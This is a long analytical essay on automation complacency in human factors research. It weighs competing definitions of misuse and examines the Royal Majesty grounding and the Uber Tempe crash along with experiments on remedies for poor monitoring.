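A person who leaves a reading closed has a different problem from one who opens it and takes nothing in, and calling both complacent would hide the difference. If researchers reserve "complacent" for people who check too little, it describes six of the 11. But it does not explain why those six left readings closed, because calling them complacent would only repeat that they checked too little.

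Complacency in this sense also differs from trust. In the same experiment, students who met an early wrong diagnosis at first trusted the aid much less, and their trust slowly recovered as it gave correct ones. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, as it should have if complacency and trust were the same thing.

The second charge is that no evidence can count against a folk model such as complacency. Suppose a controller who has missed a failure says he was worried about the automation all along. An investigator who believes in complacency can answer that complacent people do not know they are complacent. If the controller had caught the failure, the same investigator would have said he was not complacent.

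Dekker added in 2015 that the reasoning is circular when investigators infer complacency from the very failures it is supposed to explain.

Measuring how much people check before anything goes wrong avoids this circular reasoning. Bahner and colleagues compared the students who later followed the aid's wrong diagnosis with those who rejected it. The study could have found that those who followed it had checked more on the nine earlier faults, when the aid was still right, but they had checked less.

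In the same experiment, a similar prediction did fail. Students who overlooked the first fault that the aid missed had not checked significantly less beforehand than students who caught it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the result shows that the behavioral version of complacency is falsifiable, because evidence can count against it. Findings that longer experience with a reliable aid did not produce more mistakes can also count against it, and they are awkward for researchers who expect complacency to grow steadily.

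Dekker and Hollnagel's remaining criticism is that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. Aerossurance describes one example, an investigation by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch into the safety of people working on tracks while trains were running. When investigators classified such accidents and incidents since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. Aerossurance warns that the figure depends on whether the investigators used the category consistently, and that complacency may have been a convenient label. Most of what psychologists know about complacency comes from studies of people watching automated gauges, and it may have little bearing on someone walking along a railway line. Innes-Jones similarly argues that research on automation does not explain why a building worker goes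 without a hard hat.

A narrow definition avoids this criticism, but then the term rarely applies. Innes-Jones notes that Parasuraman and Manzey's definition applies only where a person is monitoring an automated system, somebody knows the optimal behavior, and that behavior has a known relation to the system's performance. Few accidents meet all three conditions. In most of them, nobody has a record of where the operator was looking or has calculated where the operator should have looked.

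### The dispute since 2004

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in 2008. They argued that the criticized ideas rested on many experiments, and that researchers could measure them through people's behavior, physiology and self-reports. They also argued that these ideas were distinct from the performance they were meant to explain. A person's mental workload, for example, can rise while they still do the job well.

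The reply mainly defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Its argument supports the concept of complacency only if complacency passes the same tests. Complacency defined as low monitoring passes them fairly well, because researchers can count looks or clicks separately from missed failures. Complacency defined as a feeling does worse, given the doubts about the questionnaires.

Dekker's 2015 article made an ethical argument as well as a logical one. Researchers sometimes defend a term like complacency or situation awareness as a working definition that need not correspond to anything real in the operator's head. Dekker considered this an evasion. Outside the laboratory, investigators treat the term as a cause, and courts hear that a pilot or soldier "lost" his situation awareness. In his view, researchers who introduced the term share responsibility for that use. A careful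 definition does not fully answer his objection, because a coroner who reads "complacent" will probably take it in the ordinary sense. This misuse is a reason to choose another word, but it does not show that the behavior is imaginary.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restated the wider complaint without discussing complacency. They argue that human factors has always compared people with machines, and therefore treats variation in how people work as a fault to remove. In their view, systems depend on this variation because designers can never fully foresee the conditions of real work. One of their examples is a study by Cook and Woods of anesthesia teams who had to use a new monitoring system during heart surgery. Before every operation, the teams went through an elaborate procedure to rearrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood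 pressure. They came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen, although the system never produced it by itself.

Hollnagel and Dekker's distinction between work as people imagine it and work as people do it matters for any monitoring standard that an analyst sets in advance. The space-station students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not needed, and their diagnoses did not suffer as long as the aid was right. An analyst who scored them against every useful reading would have recorded growing complacency in people who were only learning the job. This criticism applies less to a standard that includes only necessary readings, because a student who skipped one could not be sure that the diagnosis was right.

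### Speaking of risk instead

Innes-Jones proposed in 2012 that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask about the person's risk perception and risk tolerance. Risk perception is his estimate of how likely something bad is and how much it would matter. Risk tolerance is how much risk he will accept in pursuit of a goal. A controller who leaves an automated system unchecked may not realize that it could fail, or he may know this and decide that the time he saves is worth the risk. Learning more about the system might change his behavior in the first case, but in the second he already knows that it could fail.

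The proposal also includes a mechanism by which experience can make people less careful. Innes-Jones cites research by Dillon and Tinsley, who found that after a near miss, managers judged the hazard less likely and made riskier decisions, apparently because they took the narrow escape as a sign of safety. Aerossurance describes a similar case from the RAIB's report on a track team near Doncaster in May 2015. The team had walked back from a job without incident while trains were running. After lunch they assumed they could do it again, and a train nearly hit them. The team later agreed that complacency had played a part, but an investigator can learn more from the account of what they assumed, and why, than from the word "complacency".

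The RAIB considered Innes-Jones's approach in that report. It examined ten near misses and judged that better risk perception by the person in charge of site safety or by the signallers might have prevented five. This finding is more specific than complacency in 75 percent of cases, but it is still a judgment made after the event. An investigator who infers poor risk perception from the fact that someone took a risk is repeating the earlier circular argument. To avoid this, somebody would have to ask workers to estimate the risk before anything happened. Dekker and Hollnagel would probably object as well, since they wanted human factors to move away from states of mind that researchers can only infer.

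The language of risk also fits deliberate choices better than lapses of attention. Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as "a calculated decision", with the operator weighing a lower workload against the chance of a failure. That may describe a student who skips a time-consuming check, but not the students who opened every reading and took in nothing, because they had apparently decided that the check was worth making. A busy pilot who means to look at the altimeter and forgets has not accepted a risk either.

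For deliberate choices, Innes-Jones's terms express much the same idea as Moray's. A eutactic operator perceives the risk correctly and accepts only as much as the time and effort of checking justify. A complacent operator either underestimates the risk or tolerates too much of it. The word "complacent" does not distinguish between these errors, which is the main practical reason to prefer her terms when the evidence allows.

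### Which definitions survive

The two objections do different damage to the four definitions of complacency that researchers and investigators have used.

| Complacency as | If a good operator can also miss failures | If the word must do more than relabel a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling of self-satisfaction | Survives, but nobody can infer the feeling from a miss | Fails, unless someone measures the feeling beforehand and it predicts misses |
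| A belief that trouble is unlikely | Fails as a criticism of the operator when the belief is correct | Survives if someone records the belief before the failure |
| Monitoring below a standard, with a missed failure | Survives only if the standard allows for the cost of checking | Survives as a description, if someone measures the monitoring separately |
| Monitoring below the optimum | Survives, because this is Moray's own definition | Survives as a description, but few people outside a laboratory know the optimum |

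A single missed failure does not show that the operator was complacent under any of these definitions. An investigator who has a recording of what the operator looked at can report how often the operator checked, how long the failure was visible and what else needed attention at the time. Without one, the investigator does not know whether the operator looked too seldom, looked without noticing, or was unlucky.

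## Why complacency is classed as misuse, and whose misuse it is

Calling complacency "misuse" seems to blame the operator. The classification comes from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, who divided people's dealings with automation into four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Whose conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | Operator | A pilot engages the autopilot after takeoff |
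| Misuse | Relying on automation too much | Operator | The pilot then leaves it unchecked for too long |
| Disuse | Neglecting or underusing automation | Operator | A nurse silences an alarm that has often sounded for no reason |
| Abuse | Automating tasks without due regard for the effect on people's performance | Designers and managers | A factory gives one person more machines to watch than anyone could |

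A pilot who relies too heavily on an autopilot is misusing it in this sense, even if the pilot is using it for its intended purpose and wants the flight to go well. Abuse doesn't require bad intentions either. A manager can commit it by buying a machine to save wages without considering what the remaining staff will have to do. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

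Disuse often begins with false alarms, and even a good alarm produces many of them when the danger is rare. Suppose a warning system detects every engine fire but gives a false alarm on one flight in 100, and a fire breaks out on one flight in 10,000. Crews will hear roughly 100 false alarms for each real one. Crews who stop responding are responsible for that neglect, but a designer chose the alarm setting that made it likely.

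Parasuraman and Riley wrote that overreliance "can result in failures of monitoring or decision biases", which makes complacency a result of misuse rather than an example of it. Which it is depends on whether reliance is a state of mind or a behavior. If reliance is a state of mind, it comes before the neglected check and may cause it. If it is a behavior, as Lee and See hold, then leaving an autopilot unchecked is itself a way of relying on it. Treating reliance as behavior avoids explaining poor monitoring by an overreliance that no one has observed separately.

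### Two definitions of misuse

Lee and See use "misuse" for failures that occur when people rely on automation inappropriately and "inadvertently violate critical assumptions." For example, a lane-keeping system may need visible lane markings. A driver who uses it on a snowy road without realizing this violates a critical assumption, and if the car leaves the lane, he has misused the system. The definition excludes a driver who knowingly takes this risk, because his violation is not inadvertent, though his reliance is at least as inappropriate. It also excludes a driver who relies on the system inappropriately but gets home safely, because no failure occurred.

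*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, takes its definitions of misuse and disuse from decision theory. Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring greater gains or smaller losses, and disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would. This definition of misuse covers the driver who knowingly takes a chance, but it doesn't specify whether to judge the choice by what the person could expect beforehand or by what happened. Whenever an aid turns out to be wrong, ignoring it would have been better on that occasion, but relying on it may still have been the best policy if it is right 99 times in 100.

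In their own measurements, Dzindolet and colleagues classified participants' errors in hindsight, as misuse if the automated aid had been wrong and disuse if it had been right. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half contained a soldier, who was sometimes well camouflaged. After each photograph, the aid, a "contrast detector", reported whether a soldier was present. It was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants then gave their own answers, with no time limit. Their error rate was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. The researchers concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it, whatever its reliability.

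The gap between .27 and .13 shows only that the aid influenced people, as a useful aid should, not that they relied on it too much. If the photographs were equally hard in both cases, someone who ignored the aid would make errors equally often whether it was right or wrong, but someone who gave it any weight would make more errors when it was wrong.

To judge whether the aid influenced participants too much, one has to compare their results with what they could have achieved by relying on it more or less. The estimates here assume that both rates applied to every group and treat them as simple shares of wrong answers, although the researchers derived them from a signal detection analysis. With the 90 percent aid, participants would have made about 29 errors in 200 photographs, five by following wrong advice and about 23 by rejecting good advice. Accepting everything the aid reported would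 have led to only 20 errors, so by the decision-theoretic definition they relied on the best aid too little. With the 60 percent aid, they would have made about 37 errors, compared with 80 if they had accepted everything. Whether they relied on that aid too much depends on how many errors they would have made alone.

The experiment also provides little evidence about monitoring. Each photograph had disappeared by the time participants answered, so they could not check the aid's report by looking again and could only decide how much weight to give it. The results are therefore more relevant to automation bias than to complacency.

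In related studies, people saw the aid's answers only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the change from misuse to disuse to the timing of the aid's answers, but the studies also differed in whether people could combine their own judgment with the aid's on every photograph or had to choose between the two. Still, the result is evidence against a general human tendency to rely on machines too much.

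### From not checking to misuse

The argument for classing complacency as misuse has three premises:

1. An operator who leaves an automated task unchecked is relying on the automation to do it.
2. Relying on automation more than its reliability and the stakes warrant is overreliance.
3. Overreliance is misuse.

If reliance is a behavior, the first premise is nearly always true. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot but is too busy to look at the altimeter still relies on the autopilot to hold altitude. The main exception is when someone else is checking. A captain who doesn't look at the altimeter because the first officer is watching it relies partly on the first officer.

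The second premise leaves out the attention that checking takes from other tasks. How much reliance is warranted depends on the automation's reliability, the stakes, and what else needs the operator's attention. As written, the premise could lead us to fault the operators Moray defended, who divide their attention sensibly and sometimes miss a failure. The third premise is true by definition for Parasuraman and Riley, but for Lee and See it is true only if a failure follows and the operator acted inadvertently.

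The table applies the rival definitions to three operators.

| Operator | Lee and See | Decision theory, judged beforehand | Decision theory, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks too seldom, but the automation never fails | No misuse, because there is no failure | Misuse | No misuse |
| Checks at the cost-optimal rate and misses a failure | No misuse, if he knows the automation can fail | No misuse | Misuse |
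| Has no time to check and misses a failure | No misuse, if he knows the risk | Misuse only if he had a better option | Misuse only if he had a better option |

Judging operators after the outcome is known means blaming the careful one but not the careless one. Judging them before the outcome is known gives more sensible answers, but an investigator then needs a record of how often the operator checked the automation and an estimate of how often it fails. Under Lee and See's definition, the careless operator would also count as misusing the automation if "misuse" meant the inappropriate reliance itself, with any failure as its consequence.

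The operator with no time may have more machines than one person can check often enough. If he could switch some off or ask for help, leaving them all running may be misuse. If his employer has ruled out both, he has no better option, and it is the employer who chose to run the machines with less checking than the stakes warrant.

### What people cannot do

The same defense might excuse far more operators if no one can monitor well. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue that people cannot maintain perfect vigilance, meaning absolute and uninterrupted awareness of their surroundings. They report no new data but cite research showing that attention rises and falls several times a second and that activity in the brain networks supporting it fluctuates during long tasks. They also cite studies of lifeguards, whose detection of drowning swimmers fell significantly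 within ten minutes, regardless of experience.

Elite soldiers and experienced Buddhist monks can sustain attention for unusually long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the usual decline. Sharpe and Tyndall respond to these apparent counterexamples by arguing that these people manage their attention better but still have lapses. They conclude that employers should stop depending on training and willpower and should design systems that allow for lapses.

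If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, an operator does not misuse automation merely by failing to be perfectly vigilant. But few monitoring tasks require perfect vigilance. An officer who must compare two position readings once an hour can do so even if his attention fluctuates several times a second. A standard that requires him to catch 95 percent of failures also allows some lapses. The objection is strongest when a failure does harm within seconds and could come at any time in a shift of several hours, because even a short lapse can then keep the operator from responding in time.

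It also matters why the operator stopped watching. Everyone's mind wanders, but that does not mean an operator who starts reading a novel could not help it. An operator who cannot keep watching may still be able to choose whether to use the automation. If a driver knows that he cannot supervise his car for three hours without a break, his misuse is planning to do so, rather than a lapse in the second hour. Many drivers may not know their limits, since people in the Macquarie University simulator study overestimated how ready they were to respond.

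### When misuse begins with a designer or manager

Abuse leads to misuse when designers or managers create conditions in which people will probably rely on automation too much. One sign of such conditions is that most other competent people would behave as the operator did in the same job, so replacing the operator will not solve the problem.

This does not automatically excuse the operator, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. If a manager made overreliance likely but the operator still had the information, time and training to avoid it, each is responsible for what they could have done differently. In two accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, operators relied too much on automation and companies had made this more likely, but the operators had very different reasons for not noticing the danger.

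### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes later. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. This estimate did not allow for wind or current, which gradually pushed the ship off course. The next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

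The officers did not notice the problem for about 34 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See give. The receiver had chirped for one second when it changed mode. After that, it showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position, in characters much smaller than those showing the position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat.

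The officers looked at the receiver regularly. The master required them to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, and they copied the coordinates from the GPS display without noticing the two abbreviations beside them. This routine looked like a check but could not reveal the error, because the chart and the automatic map used the same GPS data.

They also depended on an alarm that could not detect this failure. It was designed to sound when the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, both calculations took their speed and heading from the same instruments, so they gave matching positions while the ship drifted.

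The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from land and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the error had grown steadily, it would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers should have been deliberately cross-checking the systems but were not.

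Such a check would have been well worth the effort. If an officer spent a minute on it every hour for three and a half years, roughly as long as the officers had found the system reliable, the checks would take about 511 hours. If they prevented one $7 million grounding, they would pay for themselves as long as an officer's time cost less than about $13,700 an hour. Even if such a failure came only once in 350 years, the limit would be about $137 an hour. On this rough estimate, the officers relied on the GPS more than was warranted, even without hindsight. Their conduct also fits Lee and See's definition, because they inadvertently violated the assumption that the receiver had a satellite signal.

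The second officer's conduct in the last hours was a different problem: automation bias, made worse by a false report to the master. Lookouts reported red lights that were not normally visible from the shipping lanes, but he did nothing. He did not see a buoy that should have marked the route but told the master that he had, explaining later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He again did nothing when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. By that point, he had evidence that the ship was off course, but he preferred the automated map.

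The designers and the company had made overreliance more likely. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. This fault in communication between two machines need not count as abuse. Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse better fits other decisions, which directly affected what a person could notice. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one. The autopilot's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it, so the manufacturer knew about the danger.

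Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, had not bought the manufacturer's training, and none of the four officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge. They had also seen "DR" and "SOL" many times during brief GPS disturbances, and may have learned to ignore them. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it.

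Other trained officers might easily have missed two small abbreviations in another room, but most would have been less likely to ignore a missing buoy, strange lights and their own lookouts. The abuse therefore explains much of the failure to notice the mode change, but little of what the second officer did that evening.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the automation detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded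 her previous positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. The engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard if this would only soften a crash. Uber was depending on the operator to step in.

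The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down toward the phone for nearly a third of the trip, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

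The recording shows that she was monitoring too little, which would have been clear even if the car had completed the trip safely. This answers the objection that investigators infer complacency from the accident it is supposed to explain. The recording does not show why she monitored too little. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and she had completed the test route 73 times with the automation driving. But the investigators did not establish that she would have stayed off her phone while driving an ordinary car.

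Whatever the reason, her conduct was misuse by the decision-theoretic standard, since a television show is not worth the risk of killing someone. It fits Lee and See's definition less well, because she knew her job was to watch the road and so her neglect was not inadvertent. She may, however, have wrongly assumed the car would brake for a pedestrian. The limits of human attention do not excuse her, because she could have put the phone away.

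The demands on the operator count against the job Uber had designed, because nobody could watch so closely for so long without a lapse. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the operator would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop in time. Looking away for two seconds at that moment would have been too long. Uber recommended a break after two and a half hours of driving but required one only after four and a half.

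The company had also removed safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them. Uber solved the interference problem after the crash by changing its radar's frequency, so it could have kept this safeguard.

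Managers had good reason to expect operators to use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed recordings and identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained nine. But supervisors rarely looked at recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of this operator, who had received a performance award a few months earlier.

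The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Because the NTSB does not assign blame, the order of these findings does not rank anyone's guilt.

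The operator had a clear view of the road, enough time to act and an easy alternative to what she was doing, so the misuse was hers. Uber's decisions were abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and they would have been dangerous even with a better operator. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and on any of those trips even a conscientious operator could have looked away for two seconds at the wrong moment.

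## What makes operators monitor more, and what does not

Uber banned phones in its test cars and fired or retrained the operators it caught using them. Employers often respond to poor monitoring this way, but rules and retraining may not change what makes people look away. If complacency comes from how people divide their attention among competing tasks, reminding them of what they already know should do little, while a remedy should work when it gives them more reason to check the automation, makes each check quicker or easier, or makes a failure noticeable to someone looking elsewhere.

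### Practice, instructions and a second person

In 2001 Singh and colleagues gave people up to 60 minutes of extra practice in the flight simulation, but they still became complacent. Practice could have helped by making tracking easier and leaving more time for the gauges, but it gives people no reason to spend that time on the gauges rather than on tracking even better. The result mainly counts against the idea that people miss failures because the tasks are new to them. An hour is short compared with a career, but experienced pilots and controllers have missed failures too.

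Instructions to monitor have also worked poorly. In the 1993 experiment, the people who missed most of the failures had been told to supervise the program, though they had also been told to focus on the manual tasks. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested instructions more directly in *Automation Bias and Errors*, with students working alone or in pairs. Telling the students to verify the automated aid's reports did not reduce their errors. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing something the aid did not report).

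The attention account can explain that difference. Wrong advice arrives at a definite moment, and a trained person can remember to check it then. A silent failure gives no such cue, so the person would have to keep checking throughout the session, which would take attention away from other work.

Skitka and colleagues found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. A second person should help if the two look independently. Suppose a failure does harm after a minute and each person looks at random about once a minute. One person would miss 37 percent of failures, and two would miss only 14 percent. Perhaps the people in the pairs relied on each other and each looked half as often, or both looked at the same things at the same time.

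In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional crews. Crews did no better than single pilots had, and neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify had any effect. After a false warning of an engine fire, some pilots remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A colleague or a prompt may get a pilot to look at a display without ensuring that he takes in what it shows.

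These studies do not show that Uber was right to put one operator in each car instead of two. A second operator could have handled the tablet while the driver watched the road, which would help even if two people watching the same road were no better than one.

### Giving the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had better results when they briefly returned an automated task to manual control. People performed the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for three 30-minute sessions while a program monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the gauges without the program for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting failures poorly did this. Control groups kept the program throughout.

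All the groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that were given ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterward. A chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999) cites this result as evidence for adaptive automation, in which people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change.

The finding fits the attention account, since people doing a task by hand have to look at it and may keep doing so for a while afterward. They also deal with every malfunction themselves, so they learn how common malfunctions are. Under either explanation, the benefit should fade once the automation has been working again for long enough. The experiment could not show how soon, because it ended 40 minutes after the manual period.

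Temporarily returning a task to manual control raises monitoring, but it takes attention from other tasks in the meantime. In one experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 people alternated between ten-minute periods with and without automation, while a control group of six never had any. Automating another task improved their tracking and helped them spot gauge changes faster. Returning a task to manual control would remove such benefits during the manual period. But the benefits shrank as people gained practice, and performance after the return to manual control was not significantly worse than before the automation. A skilled operator might therefore lose little by taking a task back for ten minutes.

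Timing matters more when the workload varies. According to the chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, an adaptive system may make performance worse if it reallocates tasks at the wrong moments. A pilot who suddenly has to fly by hand during a difficult approach may monitor the altitude better but neglect the radio.

### Accountability and priorities

Operators have more reason to check a machine if they must answer for its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with 181 participants. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not. Accountability for something else, such as tracking, did not have this effect.

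We would expect that pattern if people attend to whatever they will have to justify. It also suggests that holding a controller accountable only for how quickly he handles traffic would not make him check his conflict detector more often. Accountability does not make checking easier, so the extra time has to come from other tasks or from rest. If the penalty for a miss is severe enough, an operator may check far more often than is worthwhile.

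The experiment was short, and participants expected to explain themselves soon afterwards. Workplaces can have accountability rules that nobody enforces. Uber, for example, recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

Variable-priority training also tries to change people's priorities directly. A person practices several tasks together, concentrating on a different one each time, to learn how to move attention between them. Metzger and colleagues tried this in 2000 as a remedy for complacency and found only a trend toward better detection of failures. This result fits poorly with the attention account, which predicts that such training should work well. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit, or people may have learned to shift their attention but had no reason to shift it to the gauges once the training ended.

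### Making a failure easier to notice

A more noticeable signal can help an operator who is looking elsewhere. *Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared ways of alerting pilots in a simulator when the autopilot changed mode without a command. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster when they felt a vibration than when they had only the usual visual display. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

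This reduces how much the pilot needs to look at the mode display. It does not cure complacency, because he may look no more than before, but it is often the better solution. It could have helped aboard the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers missed the GPS receiver's brief chirp and small abbreviations. Drivers holding the wheel may have had a similar advantage in the 2025 trial, where they reacted sooner to a silent failure.

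Moving a display does not have the same effect, as experiments with gauges in the center of the screen showed. A central gauge is easy to look at, but nothing about it attracts attention when the program fails, especially if a green "OK" light stays on. A salient signal also works only if something detects the failure. In the Miami radar fault of 1976, the warning indicator had failed too, so making it louder would not have helped.

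### Showing the grounds for a recommendation

Transparency in this field means displaying what an automated system is doing or why. An operator who can see the reasons for a recommendation might check it faster, but reading them takes time from other tasks.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) at the US Army Research Laboratory tested how much of an agent's reasoning to show its operator. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city for three half-hour missions. They also watched camera views for hostile targets and answered a commander's questions. Six times in each mission, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the map and the commander's messages.

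One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. In a second experiment, another 60 people received more detailed reasons and saw map symbols for events on the proposed detour as well as on the current route. The table gives the average number of mistakes per person over three missions.

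| Message | Less map information: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Less map information: good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | More map information: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | More map information: good suggestions rejected, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| With the reason and the report's age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

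In the first experiment, showing operators the reason for each suggestion cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions from 54 to 19 percent. The reason probably made checking easier, because someone who knows that a suggestion is based on a report of a possible bomb can look for that report instead of reviewing everything on the map. Adding the report's age removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that people did not know how to interpret the age and so deferred to the program.

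The reasons did not significantly change how hard people felt they were working, how long they took to decide, or how many hostile targets they found. However, the simulation paused while they considered each suggestion, unlike a real convoy, which would keep moving. Reading the message therefore took no time from their other tasks.

The experiment measured whether people accepted bad advice, not how much they looked at the evidence. The experimenters had also told everyone that the detours were at least as safe as the original route, so accepting every detour to save effort may have been sensible in practice. That instruction can't explain why showing the reason helped, though, because all three groups received it.

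People who saw the reason alone made the fewest mistakes, but they rated the program less usable than either of the other groups did, and they trusted it less than those who also saw the report's age. A designer who chose a display by asking users which one they liked could therefore easily have chosen a worse one.

With more map information, people accepted only about one wrong suggestion each, and the type of message made no significant difference. But they rejected three or four good suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment. Counting both types of mistake, people who saw the reason made about 2.2 errors with less map information and 4.7 with more. They also took about five seconds longer per decision. The extra information seems to have replaced some misuse of the program with disuse. However, this compares separate experiments, and the longer messages may have contributed.

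### A conflicting result from Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, concluded that transparency was harmful. They had 24 US Army aviators perform four tasks at once in four ten-minute simulator sessions, with automation that could take over any of the tasks. In two sessions, a panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the levels at which the system would add or remove automation. In the other two, the aviators saw only the switches for each task.

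Vogl and colleagues report that the panel raised workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and at "system monitoring", in which they had five seconds to press a button when a light came on. But the average scores in their data were slightly better for monitoring and better for multitasking with the panel. The researchers gave performance scores a minus sign so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. Without the minus sign, the average monitoring score was about 67 with the panel and 65 without it, and multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with it and 0.63 without. The aviators' workload ratings after each session were almost identical, about 61 out of 100 either way.

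The same problem affects the results on situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues report that aviators were better at anticipating events without the panel, but their average score was higher with it (0.63) than without it (0.29). Either the averages or the conclusions must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence that transparency harms monitoring. Responding to lights is also a different task from noticing that automation has failed.

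The eye-tracking results offer clearer evidence of a drawback. With the panel on screen, aviators looked back at the tracking task about 19 percent less often and at the fuel task about 12 percent less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Even a panel with useful information competes with other displays for attention. Here the effect on performance was apparently small, since tracking scores barely changed. The panel did not significantly affect how much aviators looked at tasks while they were automated.

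Who controlled the automation affected how much aviators monitored the fuel task. In half of the sessions the system switched automation on and off by itself, and in the others it only suggested changes, which the aviators made themselves. Aviators spent about 26 percent of their looking time on the automated fuel task when the system made the changes, but 13 percent when they did. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a lack of trust and recommend letting pilots decide. But they did not calculate how much monitoring the automation needed, and its target score on the fuel task was only 80 percent. A designer worried about complacency might prefer system control because it made people look more, but the aviators may have been looking only to see whether the system had handed the task back.

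### Planted failures

An employer can also plant failures so that operators have more to find. Airport security services do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them.

In the 1992 experiment with alternating periods of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small faults, such as a slow drift in the automated tracking target, to measure how well people were supervising. When asked afterwards, people reported half of the faults in tracking, 40 percent of those in gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. Some may have noticed a fault and forgotten it, but employers can use the method to measure supervision before a real failure occurs.

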